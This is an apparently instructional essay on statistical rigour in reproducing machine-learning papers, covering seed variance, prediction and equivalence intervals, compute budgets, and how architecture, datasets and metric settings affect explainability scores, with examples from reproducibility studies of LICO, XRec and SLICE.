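The best of several runs scores higher than the average run even when they differ only by luck. For normally distributed results, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, a method no better than the baseline will appear to beat the baseline's average by about 0.5 points when only the best of five seeds is reported. Someone who re-implements the method correctly and reports the mean will then fall about 0.5 points short of the published score and may look for a bug that doesn't exist.

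The bias from reporting only the best run cancels out in a comparison if both methods have the same number of runs and the same spread. With equal numbers of runs, a less stable method gains an unfair advantage because its best run lies further from its mean.

Testing many metrics and datasets makes a false positive more likely. Three metrics on four datasets make twelve comparisons. If they were independent and the method had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 46%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With three paired seeds, that widens each interval from ±2.5 to ±8.9 standard deviations, so hardly any difference could be significant. It is better to name one main comparison in advance and report the other eleven as exploratory.

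*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four variants of a sparse autoencoder that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from chance. On nine others, the best variant was different for each seed. This is unsurprising if the ranking is noise, since three random picks from four variants all differ 3/8 of the time. A study that trained each variant once would still have found a winner on those nine metrics.

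### Comparing new runs with one published number

Often the paper gives one number per method and no spread. A confidence interval is the wrong tool here, because it describes where the true mean lies, and a single run can lie well away from the mean. The right one is a prediction interval, which describes where one further run would fall:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The interval's half-width is 4.97 standard deviations for three seeds, 3.04 for five and 2.37 for ten. The "1" under the root accounts for the variation in the published run. If the published number is a mean of m runs, 1/m replaces the "1".

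In the worked example, the three gains give a prediction interval of −1.1 to 2.4 points for the gain from one more pair of runs. If the paper had reported a gain of 2.0 points from a single run of each method, that gain would lie inside the interval, so the new runs would give no reason to suspect a mistake or a different setup in the paper. With the same mean and standard deviation from ten seeds, the interval would run from −0.2 to 1.5, and the published gain would need an explanation.

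A number outside the interval points to a cause other than ordinary seed variation, such as a missing detail, a bug or a paper that reports only its best seed. With few seeds, a number inside the interval is much weaker evidence that the re-implementation matches the original, because the interval is wide. The three baseline runs give an interval of 75.4 to 79.9 for a further run, so a re-implementer whose baseline was two points too weak might not notice.

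### Excluding a gain

A re-implementer who finds no significant gain can't yet say that there is none. The useful statement is that the runs exclude an average gain above a certain size. The one-sided 95% upper limit is

mean + t₀.₉₅ · s/√n

For three seeds, this t is 2.92, which gives a limit of 1.26 points in the worked example. The result could be reported as: "In our setting, the mean gain was 0.67 points over three paired seeds (95% interval −0.2 to 1.5). The runs exclude an average gain above 1.3 points, but not a gain of zero."

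This is compatible with the prediction interval. The authors may have honestly obtained a gain of 2.0 in one run, while the average gain over many seeds is smaller, at least in the re-implementer's setting. If the success criterion had been half the published gain, 1.0 point, the runs would have been inconclusive, because they are compatible with a true gain either above or below that threshold.

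To claim that two methods are equally good, one has to exclude a difference in both directions. Knopov and Shvai do this with two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely inside a margin ±δ fixed in advance. For two methods that are truly equal, an 80% chance of success takes roughly

n ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

runs per method. They applied this to their own earlier comparison, which had two runs per method and a difference of 0.006 in AUC. The margin was 0.01, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. With s = 0.008, the formula gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. Two runs had about a 3% chance of establishing equality even if it was exact. By the same reasoning, a re-implementer who only wants to exclude a gain of 0.01 would need about nine runs per method.

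Knopov and Shvai stress that the figure of 12 depends on a spread estimated from four runs, and that the true requirement could be from 4 to several hundred or more. They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. When they tried this on the 1,000 networks with five pilot runs per method, two thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread brought the success rate to about 80% for the wider of two margins, but required more runs.

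*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for detecting a paired gain, based on a pilot of about ten seeds and the smallest gain worth having. If the standard deviation is 0.35 and the smallest gain worth having is 0.5, the normal approximation, n ≈ 7.85 s²/gap², gives four seeds. Using the t distribution raises that to seven, so the approximation can give too few seeds at the small counts most students can run.

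### Seeds and claimed margins in published research

These calculations matter most when published gains are close to the spread between seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on five tasks with images, text and proteins, varying one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. The combined variance was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

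In simulations of common ways to compare two methods, comparing single runs declared a winner in about 10% of cases where there was no true difference, and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement rarely gave false alarms but missed about 90%. The rule that worked best is based on how often method A beats method B across paired runs. It requires good evidence that the true share is above one half and could reach 75%. This rule gave false alarms in about 5% of cases and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Because it takes the spread between runs into account, it can find improvements that a fixed threshold misses.

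Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, found much larger variation. They trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting fake news and answering yes/no questions. The scores of older statistical models such as logistic regression hardly changed between seeds. Four of the five transformers varied widely, but T5 was much more stable. The abstract reports a standard deviation of F1 above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases, but the tables show only eight, with a ninth at 0.073. Resampling the test set gave a spread of about 0.015 or less. Papers that used these models had claimed improvements of 0.008, 0.0132 and 0.0173. With a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take almost 400 seeds per method.

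Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model, so some runs may have failed to train. They reply that tuning would be a defence only if researchers could reasonably pick a seed after seeing validation or test results. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because choosing a better learning rate is different from choosing a lucky seed. One of their RoBERTa models has a recall of exactly 0.50 with no variation when they resample the test set, as a model that always gives the same answer would. Better settings might have prevented such failures. The spread also depends heavily on the task. Knopov and Shvai report standard deviations in accuracy of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.061 for copies of the language model BERT on three tasks. Yuan and Zobel's results are a strong reason to measure the spread in other experiments, but not to assume it will be the same size.

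Three seeds are sometimes enough. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods for improving a language model by training it on its own answers, and lists the change in accuracy for each of three seeds. The intervals below are calculated from those figures.

| Method | Change for each seed | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | +0.056, +0.056, +0.069 | +0.060 | +0.042 to +0.079 |
| Majority voting | +0.040, −0.028, −0.010 | +0.001 | −0.087 to +0.088 |

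For STaR, the gain is about eight times the spread across seeds, so three seeds are enough to establish it. For majority voting, someone who had run only the first seed would have reported a gain of four points, but the three seeds together don't show whether there is a gain.

### When one seed is enough

A group with only one or two GPUs often doesn't need to train every network ten times. Grad-CAM involves no random step, so rerunning it with a new seed on the same downloaded network would add nothing. RISE draws random masks, but repeating it requires no training.

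Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested a single-seed result of this cheap kind. To show that certain attention heads matter for a task, he switched them off and compared the effect with switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The random control originally used one seed. He then drew eight more sets of random heads for each of three language models:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads on | Original control | Mean of eight new controls | Range |
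|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

Xu concludes that one seed is enough if the control's effect is small and in the expected direction, but that a large or surprising effect needs at least five. The rule would have required more seeds for the misleading 36%. It is less safe when the first effect is small, because a single draw can't show whether the spread is small. On Pythia, one draw lowered accuracy to 0.65% and another raised it to 28.30%, so a small effect on the first draw would have been luck. Extra draws require only a few more evaluations of a finished model, so there is little reason to skip them.

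*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also accepts a single seed in some cases. Its example is a measurement that varied by only about 1.6 percentage points across a range of settings, which suggested that the result did not depend on a lucky choice. The guide explicitly rules out relying on a single seed for a 2-point accuracy gain from training, because variation within one trained model doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The same reasoning applies to a claimed gain from a training-time explanation method such as LICO.

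A single run can also be informative if the noise has already been measured. Chanin scored one fixed sparse autoencoder five times on each metric and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.008 for one accuracy metric and 0.083 for another metric, almost as large as that metric's average score of 0.094. These thresholds cover only noise in the metric, so they don't apply to claims about retrained autoencoders. Chanin also suggests thresholds of about 1.6 standard deviations for averages of three scores and 1.0 for averages of five, but his formula gives 2.27 and 1.46.

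For claims that do require training, the cheapest improvement costs no extra runs. Many researchers change only the initial weights between runs and keep the data split and everything else fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that such runs share whatever luck the fixed choices brought. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs that this causes, the variance of the mean of k runs is

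V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between runs, the variance of the mean never falls below V/2, half the variance of a single run, so a hundred runs give no more precision than two independent ones. In the paper's experiments, 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were no more precise than two independent runs on any task. When the data split, data order and other random choices also varied, 100 runs were as precise as between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. That took 21 hours of computing, while repeating the search for good settings for each run as well took 1,070 hours. A student with five runs can do the same by giving each run a new data split as well as new initial weights, and using the same five splits for the baseline so that the comparison can be paired.

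## Smaller datasets, other architectures and limited compute

Ten training runs per method are feasible for a small network on small images. Most student teams can't do that many on the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs, so they shrink the experiment, as the teams that re-implemented LICO did. Students train on part of the data, choose a smaller network, stop after fewer epochs (passes through the training data), compute at lower precision, or use a free model instead of a paid one. Each change can move the experiment outside the setting that the original claim covers.

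### Fair tests and new questions

A smaller experiment still tests a paper's claim if the claim's exact wording covers the substituted dataset, architecture or compute budget. In that case, a failure counts against the claim. Otherwise, the experiment addresses a new question.

A student who tests RISE on a ResNet-18 trained on 80 ImageNet classes is using a network covered by the claim that RISE explains image classifiers better than LIME, but not by the claim that RISE has an insertion score of 0.7267 on ResNet50. Many papers make both kinds of claim, the general one in the abstract and the narrow one in a table, and the student should give a separate verdict on each.

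Papers rarely state every condition their claims depend on. A claim about image classifiers, for example, assumes that the network has finished training, and hardly covers one that is right 10% of the time. A new setting is reasonable if the baseline reaches the accuracy others get with the same network and dataset. If the baseline falls far short, the lack of a gain could just mean that no method works well in that setting.

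### What each substitution changes

An experiment with fewer test images still measures the same thing, but less precisely. With a tenth of the images, the standard error of an average is about 3.2 times as large.

Cutting the training data or the number of classes produces a different model. A network that has to tell a goldfish from 999 other classes, some of them fish, may need the shape of the fins, while one trained on ten very different classes may need only the colour orange. Cutting the number of classes also changes the scores. Once the program has deleted every pixel, the network always receives the same blank image, so the probability it gives to the correct class averages 1/10 over ten equally common classes and 1/1,000 over a thousand. The deletion score of 0.1076 that Petsiuk and colleagues report for RISE on ImageNet would be close to the lowest score to expect on a ten-class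 subset.

A smaller network is often a better substitute for a larger one than its size suggests. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained or fine-tuned 11 networks on three datasets with three seeds each and checked how well five explanation methods marked the regions people had outlined. Larger networks did no better in most comparisons. On chest X-rays with COVID-19, Grad-CAM scored 0.258 on ResNet-18 and 0.253 on ResNet-101, which has almost four times as many weights. This supports using the smaller network for claims about localisation, but Cedro and Chlebus didn't test whether a gain from a new training method carries over between network sizes.

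Stopping training early can matter more. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 80-class subsets of ImageNet and saved them at ten stages, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that splits a layer's activity into recurring visual patterns. Two faithfulness scores for CRAFT rose with accuracy on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt but barely changed on VGG16. Grad-CAM maps became more sensitive to small changes in the image as VGG16 and ResNet50 trained, although the abstract reports that sensitivity fell for ResNet50.

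Stopping training early may change the rankings of explanation methods less than their scores. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the rankings remarkably consistent between checkpoints of one training run. Early stopping matters more when the method being tested is applied during training. A method that only makes the network learn faster will beat the baseline after 20 epochs but match it after 200, while the gain from one that prevents overfitting may not have appeared by epoch 20.

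Lower precision usually means storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. In the common float16 format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, and anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. The predicted class seldom depends on such small differences. But the gradient for a single pixel can be tiny, so a gradient-based map may lose detail while accuracy stays the same. Re-implementers can train in 16 bits, compute the explanations in 32, and compare the two formats on a few images.

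### Why the architecture matters to an explanation

Grad-CAM depends on a network's last feature maps as well as its outputs, whereas accuracy depends only on the outputs. The resolution of those feature maps varies with the architecture and the image size. ResNet50 shrinks an image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 grid, while VGG produces a 14 × 14 grid from the same image. At 512 × 512 pixels, the size Göller and colleagues used, ResNet50 produces a 16 × 16 grid. At 32 × 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the unmodified network produces a single cell, so Grad-CAM can only colour the whole image evenly. Students who use small images therefore have to change the network's early layers or use an earlier feature map, and the paper they are reproducing probably describes neither.

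Vision transformers raise another problem, the choice of layer for Grad-CAM. These models cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and exchange information between tokens through attention. In the standard version, ViT-B/16, the classifier reads only one extra "class token", so the final patch tokens do not affect the class score and receive no gradient. Grad-CAM therefore needs an earlier layer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used the normalisation layer at the start of the last block, while Cedro and Chlebus used a different normalisation layer. Nishankar and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with two programs that differed in library and layer choice. The average sensitivity of the maps to small image changes was 1.94 with one program and 0.27 with the other.

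Some methods are not defined for certain layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among its inputs. In a simple layer, if two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit, they get 75% and 25% of its relevance. Every type of layer needs its own rule, and attention doesn't simply add up its inputs. AttnLRP supplies rules for standard attention, but its published software has none for the variants in six of the seven transformer-type networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested. The software would still produce maps for those six networks by falling back on generic rules. Nishankar and colleagues sensibly left those entries blank, because the scores would have come from a different algorithm. A student who swaps the network without checking for such a fallback could report that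 AttnLRP failed when the software had used generic rules instead.

### Rankings that change

Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 methods to eight downloaded networks and 1,000 photographs. The scores below are the share of photographs in which the pixel the method ranked highest fell inside a box around the object. Choosing a pixel at random would score about 0.6. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image.

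| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer with local windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM shares first place on ResNet-50 and comes last on EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT's grid is 7 × 7, like Swin's, so grid size doesn't explain the drop. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, spreads information so evenly over the grid that the map's peak no longer marks the object. The drop also appears with a stricter score, the share of the map's total weight that falls on the object. Grad-CAM falls from 0.58 to 0.27 on that score, while VarGrad,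 a relative of SmoothGrad, stays almost level at 0.58 and 0.57.

Over all pairs of networks, the average rank correlation between the orderings was 0.35, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 there and chance can easily reorder them. The large drops are better evidence, but the networks also differ in size, from 9 to 88 million weights, and there is only one trained copy of each, so part of the effect may not come from the architecture.

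Changing the dataset can also change how the methods rank. These scores from Cedro and Chlebus are averages over three seeds, all for ResNet-18. Each score is the share of a method's K top-ranked pixels that fall inside an outline drawn by a person, where K is the number of pixels in the outline.

| Method | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Collapsed-lung X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 0.345 | 0.313 | 0.012 |
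| Plain gradient | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.228 | 0.347 | 0.029 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.228 | 0.345 | 0.027 |
| Random pixels (average share of image outlined) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and records how much the predictions worsen, drops from first place to last. The bottom row gives the chance level, which depends on the size of the outlines, as a baseline for the other scores. On the lung X-rays, feature permutation and Grad-CAM do no better than chance, so their order there means little.

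On the pet photographs, Grad-CAM was the best of the five methods on all nine convolutional networks and the worst on both transformers, but Nishankar and colleagues found it the best localiser on ViT-B/16. The two teams used different layers, images and scores, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the disagreement.

The choice of explanation method can also change which network appears more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much saliency maps for chest X-rays overlapped before and after fine-tuning. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.777 against 0.699) but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690). They call this a complete reversal, though ResNet50V2 came last both times.

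If a re-implementer replaces ResNet50 with a transformer and finds that method A no longer beats method B, the result is fairly ordinary. It counts against a claim that A beats B on image classifiers in general. To test the published ResNet50 results, the re-implementer would have to run both methods on ResNet50 too, which for a post-hoc method means downloading one more trained network.

### XRec with Llama 3 as the evaluator

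XRec, by Ma and colleagues (2024), generates a short text explaining why a recommender system suggested a book or a restaurant. A graph network turns each user and item into a list of numbers, based on who bought or reviewed what. A small trained adapter translates these numbers into inputs for the language model Llama 2 and injects them into every layer. Llama 2 then generates the explanation from these inputs and written profiles of the user and the item. Ma and colleagues compared the explanations with reference texts using several automatic scores, including GPTScore, which uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to rate how well the two texts agree in meaning.

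Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, retrained XRec with the public code at the University of Amsterdam. The four students replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama 3.1 8B, a free model, and called the result LlamaScore. They gave two sets of verdicts:

| Claim, as the students word it | In the results section | In the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| XRec consistently outperforms the baselines | Rejected | Limited support |
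| Every explanation is unique | Validated | Supported |
| User and item profiles improve the explanations | Rejected | Limited support |
| Injecting the user and item numbers improves them | Validated | Supported |

The substitution weakened the evidence for the first claim most. XRec's LlamaScores are 15 to 21 points below the published GPTScores, for example 67.1 against 82.6 on Amazon books. Llama 3 may be a stricter evaluator, the retrained XRec may write worse explanations, or both. The students never scored the older systems with Llama 3, so LlamaScore can't show whether XRec still beats them. Having both evaluators rate a few hundred of the same explanations would show how much of the drop comes from the change of evaluator, if OpenAI still offers the original one.

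For the other scores, the students compared their own XRec results with the published baseline results, which is valid only if both teams computed the scores identically. The repository lacked the code for one score, BARTScore, so the students wrote it after asking Ma and colleagues for details. Their XRec beat the published XRec on BARTScore by 0.6 to 0.7 on all three datasets, although most of its BERTScores, another measure of similarity, were lower. Such a large increase on every dataset suggests that the two teams' metric code differed. The students' rejection of the claim that XRec "consistently outperforms" the baselines has better support. On Amazon books, an older system called PETER had a BERTScore precision of 0.428, higher than both the new XRec (0.396) and the published one (0.419). If the claim covers every score, it was therefore too strong for the original table as well.

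The students tested the claims about profiles and injection by comparing versions of XRec that they trained and scored themselves. The change of evaluator matters less for these claims, as long as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5-turbo would rank the versions in the same order. But the students rejected the claim about profiles because of one result on Google reviews, where BERTScore was 0.403 with profiles and 0.410 without. They used only 300 of the 3,000 test items for this comparison to save computing time. With standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.13 across items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009 if the two sets of scores are independent, which is larger than the difference itself. Ma and colleagues' own BERTScores for that dataset are 0.4311 with profiles and 0.4310 without. A better conclusion would have been that profiles had no detectable effect on Google reviews.

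The evidence for injection is stronger. Without it, LlamaScore on Amazon books fell from 67.1 to 60.4 and BERTScore from 0.398 to 0.268. Some of the explanations generated without injection contained strings of numbers. These probably account for much of the fall in BERTScore, since the version with neither injection nor profiles scored 0.378. The students report one training run per version, so the broken output could be specific to that run. On Google reviews, they stopped training early for the version without injection but not for the full model, which makes that comparison less fair.

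The uniqueness claim doesn't depend on the evaluator. It is also very easy to satisfy, because two explanations that differ by one word count as unique. A version that received the same meaningless numbers for every user and item still scored a perfect 1.0.

### An invented budget

Suppose one training run takes 4 GPU-hours. A team could train four variants (the baseline, the full method and two ablations) on three datasets with three seeds each, which takes 36 runs and 144 GPU-hours. It could instead train only the baseline and the full method on one dataset with ten seeds, which takes 20 runs and 80 GPU-hours. Or it could follow the first plan without the two ablations, which takes 18 runs and 72 GPU-hours. The last column uses the formulas for independent seeds and assumes that accuracy varies by 0.4 points between seeds on every dataset.

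| Plan | GPU-hours | Question it can answer | Gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variants, 3 datasets, 3 seeds | 144 | Does any large effect appear, where, and which component might cause it? | 1.2 points on each dataset |
| 2 variants, 1 dataset, 10 seeds | 80 | Does the method help on this dataset? | 0.5 points |
| 2 variants, 3 datasets, 3 seeds | 72 | Does the method help on average over these three datasets? | 0.6 points for the average |

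If the paper claims a gain of 0.6 points on one dataset, the 144-hour plan probably won't detect it, while the 80-hour plan has a good chance of doing so. The third plan suits a claim about several datasets, but its average can hide a gain on one and a loss on another. Three datasets are also too few to support a general claim about datasets.

These totals leave out tuning. If the team tries eight settings for the method, it should try eight for the baseline too, or the method may win only because it was tuned more. That takes 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 hours per dataset and raises the 80-hour plan to 144 hours. If the ablations reuse the method's settings, tuning raises the three-dataset plan from 144 hours to 336. The team could often use the published settings on the original dataset, but these may not suit a smaller one, so a substitution that shortens training can add tuning time.

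Some runs will fail. In the experiments of Cedro and Chlebus, one pretrained network failed to converge on two of the three datasets with any of its three seeds, which accounted for 6 of the 99 runs. On the pet photographs, the failed runs took 6,379 seconds on average, compared with 4,039 for the same architecture trained from scratch. Adding a tenth to the compute budget to allow for this is reasonable. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a failure and report how often each method failed, because repeating only a method's bad runs without saying so would inflate its average.

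Scoring the explanations also takes time. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) reports that faithfulness and robustness metrics took longest, because they typically require several passes through the model per case. In the timings of Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds per image, while occlusion, which slides a grey patch across the picture, took 11 seconds. At that rate, explaining 1,000 images by occlusion takes about 3 hours, and a robustness metric that also explains three altered copies of each image brings the total to about 12 hours. Mishra and colleagues spent nearly 10 hours training the full XRec model on Amazon books and more than 8 hours generating the test explanations.

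Metrics that require retraining can take more computing time than everything else combined. In the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), the program deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains and records how far accuracy falls. Five deletion levels for two variants add ten runs, or 40 hours, per seed, and 400 hours for ten seeds. The team must first generate an explanation for every training image. For one 104,000-image subset used by Göller and colleagues, this would take about 46 minutes with Grad-CAM and 19 hours with RISE at the speeds above. Duan and colleagues consider ROAR too computationally demanding for large comparisons.

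Using released weights saves the most compute. *A Master Class on Reproducibility* (2026) describes a student hackathon on medical image reconstruction where participants evaluated published networks without training any, and reproduced two of three studies. The third lacked checkpoints, among other things. Evaluating released networks may be enough to test a claim about a post-hoc method, but testing a training-time method still requires new training runs. A team with 160 GPU-hours could run the one-dataset plan, which takes about 158 hours including tuning and an extra 10% for failures, if its metrics need little compute.

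## When the score is reproduced but the metric is in doubt

A re-implementer who matches the published insertion score on the right network, within the seed variance, has shown that the score is reproducible. Running more seeds won't show whether the score measures the quality of an explanation. Before asking that, the re-implementer has to know exactly which score the paper reports, because "insertion" and "deletion" can each be implemented in many slightly different ways.

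### Settings that change the score

A program that deletes pixels has to replace them with something, such as black, mid-grey or a blurred copy of the image. This choice alone can reverse the ranking of two saliency maps.

Take an image with two halves, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The left half has brightness 0.5 and the right half 1. Suppose the network computes the probability of its class as

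p = 0.1 + 0.6 · left + 0.2 · right

which is 0.6 for the original image. Map A ranks the left half first, and map B ranks the right half first.

| Fill | Map | Start | One half deleted | Both deleted | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Black (0) | B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

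Lower is better, so A scores better with black and B scores better with mid-grey. The left half is already mid-grey, so filling it with mid-grey removes nothing. How much a region matters depends on what replaces it, so neither result is a mistake. Blur has a similar effect on photographs. A blurred goldfish is still orange, so blurring hardly changes the output of a network that relies on colour, but it does change the output of one that relies on the edges of the scales.

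Patch size matters because scattered holes damage an image differently from solid ones. If a program removes 10% of the pixels one by one, following a speckled gradient map leaves small scattered holes in a photograph that is still easy to recognise, while following a compact Grad-CAM map may remove the whole head of a fish. Removing whole patches narrows that difference.

Some programs also normalise the curve by dividing it by the starting probability. This doesn't affect how two maps rank for one image and one network, but it can change the ranking of their average scores over many images, because images with a low starting probability then count for more.

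Even the direction of a score can be unclear. The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) describes a test called NEG, which masks the least important pixels first. A good map should therefore keep accuracy high for as long as possible, but the text calls lower NEG values better. It also defines a combined score, NEG minus POS, where POS masks the most important pixels first, and calls higher values of that score better. The two directions conflict, because a lower NEG reduces the combined score. A re-implementer who followed the stated direction for NEG would rank the worst map first.

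An explainer's settings can raise its score by making its task easier. For LIME, R² measures how well its linear formula fits the model's outputs, where 1 is a perfect fit. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the median R² rose from 0.545 to 0.620 when LIME sorted each numerical feature into bins before fitting. But the better-fitting formula is an explanation of the binned features, which may not be the explanation the user wanted.

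### From comparing maps to comparing models

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed insertion and deletion for comparing explanation methods on a fixed network, where two curves differ only in the order in which pixels are removed. A paper on a training-time method uses the same scores to compare two networks. The curves can then also differ because one network's probability falls faster than the other's, regardless of the order.

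A change in a network's confidence can be enough to improve its deletion score. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the gap between their logits is 4 on the full image, 1 with half the pixels deleted and 0 with all of them deleted. The probabilities are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50, which gives a deletion score of 0.74. If all the logits are halved, the network makes the same predictions and a gradient map of the logit ranks the pixels exactly as before, but the probabilities become 0.88, 0.62 and 0.50 and the deletion score improves to 0.66. Since many training methods change a network's confidence, a gain of this size could appear without any change in the explanations.

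*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports similar results on tabular data. It scores SHAP and LIME by removing the features they rank highest. For an XGBoost model, a large collection of decision trees, both explainers scored about 0.62 with either 3 or 82 features removed. With three features removed, switching from SHAP to LIME changed the score for a random forest by 0.017, but switching from XGBoost to a neural network changed LIME's score by 0.36. The metric therefore mostly reflects the type of model being explained.

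Subtracting each score from a random baseline removes much of the effect of a network's general fragility, though it can't correct for a network that depends on one tiny region. In an invented example, network A scores 0.20 when pixels are deleted in the order given by its saliency maps and 0.30 when they are deleted in random order, so the maps account for an improvement of 0.10. Network B scores 0.25 and 0.50, so its maps account for 0.25, even though A has the better (lower) raw score.

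### The red dot

Bartak, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"*, built such a network on purpose while re-implementing LICO. They put a small red dot in the top left corner of every image of one class in ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch without the usual random crops and flips, so the dot was always visible and in the same place. For the marked class, the network's saliency maps gave high importance to the dot.

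The deletion score was 0.026 for that class and 0.129 overall, so the class that the network recognises by an irrelevant mark looks by far the best explained.

The network uses the dot and the map marks the dot, so 0.026 is a fair score for the map, but not for the network. Bartak and colleagues argue that a good deletion score for a pair of network and explanation method shows only that the explanation method did well. A defender of the metric could reply that a network that relies on one simple cue is easier to explain. That is true if "interpretable" means "easy to summarise", but it doesn't support the case for LICO, whose claimed advantage is that its maps fit human expectations better.

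The experiment is indirect because it compares one class with the average over all classes within one network, whereas the LICO tables compare two networks. Bartak and colleagues also call the overall score of 0.129 comparable to their other models on this dataset, but their own baseline scored 0.243. The marked class explains almost none of that gap, because leaving it out would raise the average only to about 0.131 if all classes count equally. The missing crops and flips are a more likely cause. Their absence may have lowered accuracy, and a network that gives the correct class less probability starts its deletion curve lower. If so, the change in training alone nearly halved the deletion score. A more direct test would train two networks with identical settings, one with the dot and one without, and score the same class in both.

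### SLICE

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) changes LIME in two ways to make repeated runs differ less. It hides superpixels by blurring them rather than blackening them as LIME does, and for each image it picks the blur strength at which a linear formula best fits the network's outputs. It also fits the formula 10,000 times to resampled data and drops every superpixel whose coefficient is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

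Bora and colleagues measured consistency with a new score:

CCM = (1 − ASFE) × ARS

ASFE is the average entropy of the superpixels' signs over repeated runs. It is 0 if no superpixel ever changes sign and 1 if each is positive half the time. ARS is the average similarity of the importance rankings from two runs, with extra weight on the top ranks. A method with an ASFE of 0.2 and an ARS of 0.7 would have a CCM of 0.56.

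For fidelity they used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages how far the class probability has moved after each step:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ Δf(k), for k = 1 to L

Here L is the number of steps and Δf(k) is the change after k steps, counted as positive if it goes in the expected direction. Higher scores are better for both insertion and deletion, whereas lower is better on the usual deletion score. They used two downloaded networks and ran each method 20 times on 50 images each from Oxford-IIIT Pets and PASCAL VOC. The table combines their results with the consistency figures from the supplement to *SLICE* (2024).

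| Measure | Median gain of SLICE over LIME, range over four dataset–network pairs | Cases where LIME did better, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (CCM) | 0.60 to 0.76 | 1 |
| AOPC, insertion | 0.001 to 0.006 | 15 |
| AOPC, deletion | 0.003 to 0.01 | 19 |
| Insertion score | 0.002 to 0.008 | 48 |
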